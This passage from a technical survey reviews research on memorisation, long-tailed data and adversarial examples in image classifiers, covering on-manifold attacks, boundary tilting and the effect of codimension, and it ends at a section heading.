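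The extra test error from not fitting singletons depends on some types having frequencies near 1/n. If every type is either common or extremely rare, q is tiny, and Feldman gives a case in which ignoring every singleton adds at most 1/n to the test error in total. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no prior information about how common any particular type is.

The argument has a further gap for photographs, because a test set almost never repeats a training image exactly. Changing a network's answers only at the training images would leave its test error the same. Fitting a training image matters for test error only if the network's prediction there tends to agree with its predictions for other images of the same type. Feldman calls this coupling and shows that it holds for high-dimensional linear classifiers when the types are sufficiently uncorrelated. He considers it likely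 for nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks.

Feldman points to differentially private training, which limits how much any single example affects the result, as early evidence. One set of private models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, while the same models trained ordinarily reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training also adds random noise, however, so missing memorisation may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

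### Measuring memorisation and influence

A direct test has to compare networks that trained on an example with networks that did not. For a training set S and its i-th example (xᵢ, yᵢ), Feldman defines memorisation as

mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without example i].

Here h is the trained network, and the probability is over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. The influence of example i on a test example (x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ) is the same difference measured at the test input:

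infl(i, j) = P[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S] − P[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S without example i].

Suppose networks classify a training photograph correctly 95% of the time if they trained on it and 20% of the time if they did not. The photograph's memorisation is the difference, 0.75. If training on it also raises the accuracy on one test photograph from 40% to 70%, its influence on that test photograph is 0.3.

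Removing one example at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data: 2,000 networks for ImageNet, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Each ImageNet photograph was therefore in the training set of about 1,400 networks and left out of the training set of about 600. Comparing the two groups shows how much the photograph was memorised and how much it influenced the predictions on each test image, and the same networks can be used for every photograph.

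About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, but only by 0.8 points. Both drops were surprisingly small given that the network lost about a third of its training data.

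Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorisation of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs.

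For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in these pairs and trained 100 new networks. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 influenced test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. This matches the long-tail argument's prediction that each rare example helps with a few similar test images and has almost no effect on the rest.

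The nearest-point split cannot show that the nearest training image caused the error. Feldman and Zhang randomly chose which networks would train on each example, so apart from sampling error, any difference in accuracy on a test image between networks trained with and without an example is due to that example. Their method also does not require choosing a distance measure, and an influential image does not have to be the nearest one.

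The experiment measures something slightly different from the effect of leaving an example unfitted, because it removes the example from the training set. An unfitted example stays in the set and can still help the network learn features that the example shares with others.

Almost all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-copies or pictures from the same series, and memorising one helps the network classify the other. These pairs are artefacts of how people assembled the datasets. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those looked alike without coming from the same series.

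### Later tests and objections

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. It measures memorisation with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining the network. Like Feldman, it treats memorisation as beneficial when the data have a certain kind of long tail. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that a network can combine rare features it has memorised from different examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the proofs that memorisation is necessary in long-tailed settings but says it is unclear whether these settings resemble typical datasets.

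Becker and colleagues tested whether memorisation is necessary by suppressing it. They trained their random-label layer to predict each image's random label, while a penalty pushed the rest of the network towards features that made this impossible. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell even under a weak penalty, although training accuracy did not change. On the full ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that there was nothing to memorise, the improvement disappeared.

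They attribute the difference to the number of examples per type. With enough similar images, a network that cannot memorise them has to learn what they share, which works better on new images, but with too few, what they share may be accidental. Two further results support this explanation. The penalty no longer helped on smaller subsets of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately unequal size, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

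The evidence on each side has a weakness. Some of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 comes from test images that have near-duplicates in the training set, since the penalty did less harm when Becker and colleagues used a version without them. On ImageNet, penalising the last layer partly moved memorisation into earlier layers. When they penalised every layer, random-label accuracy dropped throughout the network but test accuracy did not improve. The ImageNet gain is therefore poor evidence that a network does better without any memorisation.

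Becker and colleagues also criticise Feldman's measure, which had a correlation of only 0.08 with their own memorisation scores for the CIFAR-100 images. They argue that it measures whether a network can predict a label from the other examples. Two similar training images can each get a low score, even if the network has memorised both, because the network can still learn the label from one when the other is removed. The objection to the name is fair, but the long-tail argument is about this kind of predictability. The same effect means that Feldman and Zhang probably undercounted in their influence results, because a test image that depends on two similar training images may not show up in any pair.

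*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* found that memorisation is often confined to about five neurons or channels. The paper also used a form of dropout to direct memorisation into chosen neurons. Switching those neurons off after training cut accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap also narrows when only training accuracy falls, so a narrower gap does not by itself show that the network is better.

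### When leaving a point unfitted helps

The clearest case is a mislabelled image of a common type. If 200 similar photographs are labelled "horse" and one is labelled "deer", the network can infer the right label from the 200, and fitting the odd one can only harm predictions on similar images. Becker and colleagues gave 10% of the ImageNet training images wrong labels and found that suppressing memorisation lowered accuracy on those images, kept it high on the rest and improved test accuracy.

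Whether a network should fit a singleton depends on how reliable its label is. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, the expected error added by not fitting the singleton is multiplied by the difference between the probability that the recorded label is correct and the probability of the next most likely label. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, leaving the singleton unfitted adds 70% as much expected error as it would if the label were certain. If they are 0.45 and 0.40, it adds only 5% as much. A network may therefore have to fit some wrong labels to reach the best expected accuracy.

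*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's notebook, shows how much fitting noise increases a regression model's error on new measurements at the training inputs. If the noise has variance σ², the true curve has an expected squared error of σ². A model that passes through every noisy training value has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the noise in the training values adds to the noise in the new measurements. This holds for every interpolating model at those inputs, but some do much better than others between those inputs.

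Memorising correct labels can also harm generalisation if a network does it instead of learning the true pattern. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, compares a network that learns the true pattern and memorises only the remaining noise with one that reaches zero training loss mainly by memorising. Only the second generalises badly, but training error does not distinguish them because both fit every training point.

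### What an unfitted region implies for perturbations

If coupling holds, a network that gets a rare training example wrong will tend to get the rest of its type wrong too. The errors fill a region, and an image well inside it may be far from any decision boundary. Suppose the only training photograph of a shaggy pony is at L-infinity distance 0.3 from a test photograph of another, and the network labels both "deer". The nearest boundary might be 0.25 from the test photograph, eight times the usual perturbation radius for CIFAR-10, so no small perturbation would change the wrong answer.

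Further training might fit the training pony by surrounding it with an island of "horse". If the island extends 0.28 in every direction, the test pony is still misclassified, but its margin is now at most 0.02, so the error is adversarially sensitive at a radius of 0.031. If the island extends 0.31, the test pony is classified correctly, though its margin may be only 0.01. Fitting a rare example can therefore make a stable error sensitive before correcting it, and the corrected prediction may also be sensitive.

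It is uncertain how often real networks have such stable regions. Coupling applies only to realistic images of one type, so the decision boundary may still be close in an off-manifold direction. A network could misclassify every photograph of a shaggy pony even though each one lies within 0.031 of an input that gets a different answer. Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity at misclassified test inputs, but their results cannot settle this question because their networks fit every training point and so had no unfitted regions.

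Becker and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 1/255 in L-infinity. Suppressing memorisation raised accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack from 16.6% to 18.0%, and under the fast gradient sign method from 23.4% to 24.9%. These gains could have come from having fewer islands, and so fewer boundaries nearby. They may also just reflect more correct answers before the attack, since accuracy on unaltered images rose by 1.5 points as well. Becker and colleagues counted only correct answers under attack, so their results don't show whether the remaining errors had become more stable.

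## Flips on the manifold: errors among realistic inputs

A network that fits every training point can still put its decision boundary in the wrong place between them. For example, images of the letter A in a single font, tilted at any angle within a 180-degree range, form a one-dimensional manifold because only the tilt varies. Suppose the network correctly classifies training letters tilted by 10 and 30 degrees but misclassifies every A tilted by 17 to 21 degrees as an H. A test letter tilted by 19 degrees is then a flip error, 9 degrees from the nearest training letter.

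### Why these flips cost test error and more data removes them

Every image in the 4-degree gap is a legible A that the source can produce. If all tilts are equally likely, 2.2% of test letters fall in the gap and the network gets them wrong. A misplaced boundary among realistic inputs always adds test error, but only a tiny amount if the source rarely produces the affected images.

New training examples come from the same source as test letters, so they land in the gap at the same rate. With 100 new letters, there is an 89% chance that at least one lands in the gap, and fitting it forces the network to correct at least part of the gap. For a gap only 0.1 degrees wide, the chance is 5%. More data therefore tends to remove wide or common regions of error before narrow or rare ones. It can also correct regions that receive no new examples, because all predictions depend on the same weights.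 Training photographs never land off the manifold, so they can't directly correct errors there.

### Searching the manifold for errors

An attack that changes pixels freely usually produces images that the source never would. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, kept their attack among realistic images by changing the input of an image generator instead. A generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The attack starts from the code z of a test image, adds a change ζ, generates the new image and computes the classifier's loss on it. It then follows the gradient back through the generator to find a better ζ. In symbols, it looks for

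the ζ that maximises loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no latent number changing by more than 0.3,

where f is the classifier, dec the generator and y the true class. Each search took up to 40 steps and had five restarts.

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image x̃ that the network does not classify as y, although y is still its most probable true class: p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other class y′. This condition excludes changes that turn one class into another. For example, if one class contains only the number 0 and the other only the number 0.1, adding 0.1 to 0 changes the true class, so the classifier should change its answer.

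They knew the exact manifold for one dataset, FONTS, because they had built it with a program that takes the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random. For EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the network sorts into male and female), they learned an approximate manifold by training a separate generator for each class, with ten latent numbers. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so they assumed that the true class stayed the same during the attack.

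They then trained the same type of network on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each size, and attacked 2,500 test images. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack finds an error. As the training set grew, test error and the on-manifold success rate fell together. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. It also appeared with other architectures and other attacks, though it was roughly a straight line for one L2 attack and a curve for another.

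On Fashion-MNIST the link was weaker. Stutz and colleagues attributed this to the generators, whose images were not close enough to the network's real generalisation errors. If a generator produces pullovers with smeared collars, the attack can find errors on images that never appear in the test set, and training on more photographs of real pullovers may do little to correct those errors. On CelebA, most of the attack's images were not very realistic, but the attack's success rate still fell as the networks generalised better.

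If the examples that the attack finds are ordinary generalisation errors, training on them should raise test accuracy. On FONTS it did, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. The gain returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of the real images, which helped more than random ones. When they used a single generator for all classes, its images often crossed the true boundary between two classes, and training on them slightly lowered accuracy.

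### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalisation?

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness "is nothing different than generalization". Their argument has three premises:

1. An on-manifold adversarial example has a non-zero probability under the data distribution.
2. Its true class is still y, and the network gives another answer.
3. A wrong answer on an input that the source can produce is a generalisation error.

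The definition guarantees that the answer is wrong, and few people would dispute what counts as a generalisation error. The premise about probability needs some repair, because each single image has probability zero when images vary continuously. The error therefore has to belong to a region where the source produces images with nonzero probability, though that probability can be extremely small. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that on FONTS the search finds hard images regardless of how likely they are.

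With that repair, the argument shows that each on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error, but not that the test error equals the attack's success rate. Test error measures how much of the manifold the network gets wrong, while the success rate measures how many correctly classified inputs have an error within reach. Suppose the 4-degree gap is split into 40 slivers, each 0.1 degrees wide and evenly spaced over the 180 degrees. The test error is still 2.2%. An attack that can tilt a letter by up to 2.5 degrees reaches the single gap from only 2.8% of the correctly classified letters, but it reaches a sliver from all of them. The two rates have to agree only when the network makes no errors on the manifold, because both are then zero.

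If the latent code has many numbers, the errors don't even have to be scattered. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images from latent numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Their proofs use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far most codes can be from any set of a given probability. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the codes, then at least

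Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t)

of all codes lie within distance t of a misclassified one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of an error. A code of d numbers has a typical length of about √d, so 2.33 is 74% of that length for ten numbers but only 7% for 1,200.

The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is less useful here because it applies to every change of prediction, including correct ones, and so holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. They prove that if no predicted class covers more than half the inputs, over 80% of inputs lie within 2L of one with a different prediction, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

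A trained network can have a moderate error rate and still have errors close to almost every input. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a generator on photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes. They replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, so that every image in the new dataset lay exactly on a known manifold. An ordinary network classified 74.72% of the test images correctly. An attack that changed each number in an image's latent code by at most 0.02 reduced its accuracy to 0.26%.

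Lin and colleagues also trained networks on on-manifold adversarial examples. The network trained with a one-step attack reached 80.77% accuracy on unaltered images and 20.19% under the on-manifold attack. The network trained with a five-step attack reached 78.10% and 27.53%. The network with higher accuracy on unaltered images was less robust to the attack, so on-manifold robustness and generalisation cannot be the same thing.

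This does not directly refute the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, who kept the training method fixed and varied only the amount of data. The labels are also less reliable, because a single generator covers all ten groups and each image keeps its original label after the attack. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be images whose true class changed. Still, the evidence supports a correlation between test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks under a fixed training method, not the stronger claim that the two are identical.

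### A task with a known true boundary

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that Stutz and colleagues put each class on a separate manifold. Real classes can touch, as when a handwritten 1 is indistinguishable from a 7. With separate manifolds, the latent space has no true class boundary, so nobody can measure how close an error is to one.

They therefore built Squiggles, a dataset of 60-by-60-pixel images that each show one curve. The task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 latent numbers determine 100 points on the curve, and these points determine both the picture and the label. A program can recompute the correct label after any change to the latent numbers. A classifier that always answers "no crossing" is right about 65% of the time.

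Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network on 66,355,200 images, using each one once. Its test error was 1.25%, compared with 2.05% for about two million images and 10.65% for 32,758 images repeated to give the same number of training steps. Even on a manifold of 20 dimensions, 2,000 times as much data would bring the nearest training image only about a third closer to a test image, so most of the improvement must come from a better-placed decision boundary.

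To locate the remaining errors, they searched for the smallest latent change that altered each curve's true label. They took the search directions from a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that the first network's errors would not bias the search. Of the misclassified curves, 53% were within an L2 distance of 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary test curves. That works out to an error rate of about 11% within this narrow band and 0.6% outside it. Many of the misclassified curves have a crossing that people also find hard to spot.

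A misclassified input can be close to the true boundary but far from the network's own boundary. Suppose the network labels a curve with a tiny crossing "no crossing". A small change that removes the crossing makes that label correct, but the prediction stays the same. Changing the prediction may require enlarging the crossing instead, perhaps by much more. Some of these errors may also not be flips, since single-pass training can leave similar training images unfitted.

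Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in two ways. Changing the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. For the on-manifold attack, which changed the latent variables, they tried nine radii between 0.01875 and 4.8. The most effective radius, 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%. The error rate was therefore 94% lower under the latent attack (5.2%) than under the pixel attack (87.1%). Larger latent changes did less damage because they altered the true label more often and tended to make the curves easier to classify.

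The attack still quadrupled the ordinary error rate of 1.25%, so a small group of correctly classified curves had errors nearby on the manifold. The new errors were closer to the true boundary than typical curves were, but farther than the ordinary errors. Kindermans and Staats explain that ordinary errors cluster at the true boundary and that some correct inputs must lie close to those errors. They accept that a few of the new errors, which were relatively far from the true boundary, could count as truly adversarial.

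The 94.8% figure may be somewhat too favourable to the network. The attack pushes the prediction away from the original label without checking where the true boundary is, and the program recomputes the label only for the final image. If the search passes through a misclassified region and then crosses the true boundary, it ends on an image that the network classifies correctly, and the earlier error is not counted.

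At 120 by 120 pixels, test error was 0.41%, lower than on the smaller images by a factor of three. The error rate under the strongest on-manifold attack was 1.38%, lower by a factor of almost four. This agrees with the trend that Stutz and colleagues found, in a setting where the labels are certain.

### Attacks on approximate manifolds of real images

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They report that on real datasets, on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Since nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, they approximated it in two ways.

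One was a generator that takes the class as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91.80% to 3.41% under the generator attack and 5.39% under a pixel attack. On MNIST, the pixel attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% under the generator attack. The pixel attack was also slightly stronger against the ordinary network on ImageNet, where Xiao and colleagues' results match those of Lin and colleagues almost exactly and so are not independent evidence. For ordinary networks under the multi-step attacks, the headline finding that generator attacks are stronger therefore holds only on CIFAR-10.

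Even on CIFAR-10, the comparison is uneven. The pixel attack could change each value by at most 8/255, while the generator attack was limited to 0.1 in the latent space but had no limit on pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images are not close to the originals. The generator also rebuilds the photograph imperfectly before the attack changes anything, and this alone may cause some errors. The paper's theoretical analysis of Gaussian data includes a separate term for this effect.

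Their other approximation gives both searches the same limit in pixels. It uses the eigenvectors of each class's covariance matrix, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the class's images vary along them. An attack restricted to the first 500 directions reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 12%, and one restricted to the last 500 reduced it to 22%. This is decent evidence that networks are more sensitive along directions in which the data vary a lot. But 500 is about 19 times Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of CIFAR-10's dimension. Although a curved manifold can extend along many directions overall, most changes to any one photograph within those 500 directions would lead off it. An attack free to use all 3,072 directions reduced accuracy the most, to 5.27%.

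The studies differ in almost everything that "on-manifold" depends on:

| Attack | What stands for the manifold | Limit on the change | True label after the attack | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and Staats, Squiggles | The program that makes the curves | 0.075 in latent L2 | Recomputed | 98.75%, 94.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, rebuilt ImageNet photographs | One generator for all classes | 0.02 per latent number | Assumed unchanged | 74.72%, 0.26% |
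| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | A generator that takes the class as input | 0.1 in the latent space | Assumed unchanged | 91.80%, 3.41% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | The first 500 eigenvectors of each class | An L2 distance in pixels | Assumed unchanged | 92.14%, 12% |

The latent radii are not comparable either, because a change of 0.1 may slightly thicken a line with one generator and produce a different animal with another. Kindermans and Staats also used over 1,300 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 contains, for an arguably simpler task. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 may therefore really have many more on-manifold errors near their test images. The attack results can't show how many, because they don't separate realistic, correctly labelled images from the rest.

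Xiao and colleagues also prove that on-manifold attacks can cause a large loss when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians. The loss in these theorems measures how badly a fitted Gaussian describes the altered data. It can rise without any change in the predicted class, so the theorems do not show how often on-manifold attacks succeed.

### How much boundary there is

In the example of the tilted letters, the single gap and the 40 slivers cause the same test error, but the gap has two boundary points and the slivers have 80. The amount of boundary is therefore different from the error rate, and is more closely related to how many inputs have an error nearby. Burfitt and colleagues developed a way to estimate the amount of boundary in real networks and asked whether it is related to accuracy.

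Burfitt and colleagues relied on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For small ε, the layer of points within ε of a smooth boundary has a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area. They drew 100,000 random points from a chosen region, ran the fast gradient sign method on each, and took the share whose prediction changed within ε as the layer's relative volume. They did this in small cubes around the training images and around boundary points on straight lines between training images of different classes. They trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

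Their abstract describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, but the results are less consistent. Around the training images, the volume reached a local minimum at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the minimum was at a rate of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3. Between the classes, however, the volume generally rose with dropout, so over much of the range it rose with accuracy.

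In fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, the pattern changed with the dataset and the training procedure. On MNIST, the best accuracy again came near the minimum of the volume around the training images, but the volume between the classes fell with dropout under one optimiser and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of the volume between the classes. On CIFAR-10, three noisy peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima of that volume. If any turning point in either curve counts as a match, some matches will occur by chance.

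The method also measures the boundary beyond realistic images, because a random point in a cube around a photograph is the photograph plus static, and nearly all such points lie off the manifold. The volume does not show whether the boundary is in the right place, and it is zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer. In most of these experiments, the networks with more dropout also trained for longer, so dropout may not be the only reason that the volume changed. For example, the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 trained for 30 epochs without dropout and 80 at the highest dropout rate.

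## Flips just off the manifold

A classifier can also be right about every realistic input and wrong about nearby inputs that the source would never produce. The network that Kindermans and Staats trained on drawn curves comes close to this. Altering the pixels ruined its accuracy, but altering the curves themselves caused over 90% fewer errors than altering the pixels did.

An example with two numbers per input shows how this can happen. Suppose every realistic input has the form (x1, 0), so the data manifold is the line x2 = 0 in a plane. The true class is positive when x1 > 0 and negative when x1 < 0. A classifier that outputs the sign of x1 + 10·x2 makes no mistakes on this line, because the second term is always zero there.

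The classifier's decision boundary is a sloping line that crosses the data line at the origin. An input at (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 along the data line to reach it. If the input can move anywhere in the plane, the shortest distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1/√(1² + 10²), or 0.0995. This shortest step goes almost straight down, 0.099 off the data line and 0.0099 along it. The input is therefore adversarially sensitive at an L2 radius of 0.1, although the nearest realistic input of the other class is ten times as far away.

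A classifier that uses only the sign of x1 has a margin of 1 at (1, 0), but it gives the same answer as the other classifier on every realistic input. The two therefore have the same accuracy on any test set drawn from the line.

### When these errors reach the test set

If real inputs scatter off the line with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true class still depends only on x1, the sloping classifier is wrong at x1 = 1 whenever x2 falls below −0.1. That is two standard deviations from the line, so it misclassifies about 2.3% of the inputs there. It misclassifies 15.9% at x1 = 0.5 and 0.003% at x1 = 2. With a scatter of 0.01, the boundary at x1 = 1 would be ten standard deviations away, and practically no real input would cross it. The margin at (1, 0) is 0.0995 with either scatter. Errors near the manifold reduce accuracy only if real inputs, with or without added random noise, fall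 where those errors occur.

Scatter can also lead training to correct the boundary. If 20 positive training examples lie near x1 = 1, there is a 63% chance that all of them are on the correct side. If they are, the network can fit them without changing its slope, and a new input at (1, −0.12) is a flip error if its nearest positive training example is at (1, −0.08). With 200 examples the chance drops to 1%, so a network that fits them all will almost certainly have to change its boundary. When the inputs lie exactly on the line, adding more data doesn't force this change.

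### What tilting a boundary costs

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how such a slope affects inputs' distances to a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. If the data do not vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction multiplies every input's distance to the boundary by the same positive factor without changing any prediction. In the example, the boundary is tilted 84.3 degrees from the vertical, and the factor is the cosine of that angle, 0.0995.

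If the data vary a little in that direction and follow a normal distribution, tilting an upright boundary by an angle θ changes a share of the predictions equal to

arctan(s · tan θ) / π,

where s is the standard deviation in the tilting direction divided by the standard deviation across the upright boundary. With a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.05 off it, the tilt of 84.3 degrees changes 14.8% of all predictions. With 0.001 off the line, it changes 0.3%.

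Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for the tilt. They trained linear support vector machines, which maximise the gap between two classes, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Under strong regularisation, the weight vector was within about 4 degrees of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Under weak regularisation, the angle was 83 degrees, the training error approached zero and the test error rose. The weights had moved into directions in which the digits vary little, because small accidental differences there helped to fit the last few training images. They never moved into directions with no variation, because doing so could not improve the fit.

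Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are sensitive for the same reason and that suitable regularisation might fix this. Kindermans and Staats's result is hard to reconcile with that view. Their network saw each training image only once, so it had little opportunity to overfit, but it was still very sensitive to pixel changes.

### Weights that training never touches

A network that starts from random weights may have a tilted boundary before training. In the line example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on x2 is a multiple of x2, which is always zero, so if this weight starts at 10, it stays at 10. The weight on x1 grows until the predictions are right. Further growth slowly reduces the tilt, but the loss is close to zero before the tilt is gone. When the weight on x1 reaches 5, the loss at (1, 0) is only 0.0067, but the margin is still only 0.45.

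*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves the same for networks with one hidden layer. Each of m hidden units computes max(0, wᵢ·x). The network multiplies each value by a fixed output weight of 1/√m or −1/√m and adds the results, and the sign of the sum gives the class. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, whose entries start as random numbers with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace of codimension ℓ. Every update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it also lies in that subspace, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value.

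It follows that at any input in the subspace, the output has a slope of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

in the directions that lead straight off it, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Here k is the number of hidden units that are active at that input. If half of them are active and nearly all directions are unused, the slope is about 0.5.

A steep slope does not guarantee a nearby boundary, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that some perturbation off the subspace changes the prediction. Its length is at most

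8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. Its direction is the same for all inputs with the same prediction.

These constants are too large for the theorem to be informative about photographs. It requires the codimension ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), so for CIFAR-10, with a codimension of 3,046, the network can have at most eight hidden units. If two of the eight count towards k′ and the output is 1, the guaranteed perturbation can be as long as 45, while a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28.

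The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism. Melamed and colleagues divided the initial first-layer weights of three-layer networks by various factors, then trained the networks on two datasets: a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights moved the boundary farther away in the unused directions and had almost no effect on its distance within the data subspace, as expected if leftover weights cause the sensitivity.

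Weight decay also shrinks leftover weights, because it multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. If each step removes 0.1%, the weight on x2 falls from 10 to 3.7 after 1,000 steps and to 0.07 after 5,000. If the weight on x1 stays at 1, the margin at (1, 0) rises from 0.0995 to 0.26 after 1,000 steps and to 0.998 after 5,000.

With a constant step size of 0.1 and a λ of 0.0005, both common settings for CIFAR-10, weight decay would shrink the leftover weights to 2% of their initial size in 78,000 steps, or roughly 200 epochs. Ordinary networks trained with weight decay are still sensitive, so weights in completely unused directions are unlikely to be the whole cause.

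Photographs may also leave few directions completely unused. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856. Training corrects the weights in these low-variance directions, but slowly. If the data have a spread of 1 along the line and 0.05 off it, the variance off the line is 400 times smaller and the correction is roughly 400 times slower. If the manifold is curved, a direction that leads off it at one photograph may run along it at another, so training can change the weights in that direction too. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open.

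### Room for errors in high codimension

Many small leftover weights can have the same effect as one large one. Replace x2 with 3,046 unused directions, each with a weight of 0.18. Together these weights have a length of 10, so the margin at x1 = 1 is again 0.0995. With 100 such directions it would be 0.48, and with one it would be 0.98. (The standard initialisation makes each weight smaller as the number of inputs grows, so in practice the effect levels off.)

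*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes a different argument based on codimension. A classifier is robust at radius ε only if it is right throughout the tube of all points within ε of the manifold. Suppose training guarantees correct predictions only within ε of each training point. If the manifold is a straight line and the training points are 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them cover the whole line, but they fill only 79% of the tube in two dimensions, 67% in three and 2.3% in 3,072. For a flat 26-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, a grid of balls that covers the whole manifold fills less than one part in 10²⁴ of the tube.

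Such poor coverage allows errors but doesn't cause them, because a classifier may also be right between the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier with training points all along the line x2 = 0 labels (1, −0.1) correctly, since the closest training point is near (1, 0). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct a pair of flat k-dimensional classes for which a classifier that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier, or at least 8,192 times as many for k = 26.

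They also tested real networks on two classes, which were parallel planes a distance of 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around the 450 training points covered both planes. Even after training against perturbations of length 1, the networks made errors under smaller ones, while the nearest-neighbour classifier made none. The networks' errors became easier to find as the codimension rose.

In another test, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each. The networks became steadily less robust as the number of unused dimensions grew. In codimension 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of pointing straight off the circle, compared with 96% in codimension 100 and 93% in codimension 500. The last two figures mean little, because a random direction would be that close about 92% of the time in codimension 100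 and practically always in codimension 500, compared with about 41% in codimension 10. Some of the perturbations may also point towards the other class rather than into unused dimensions, since the direction from one circle to the other also leads straight off the circle.

### The dimpled manifold model

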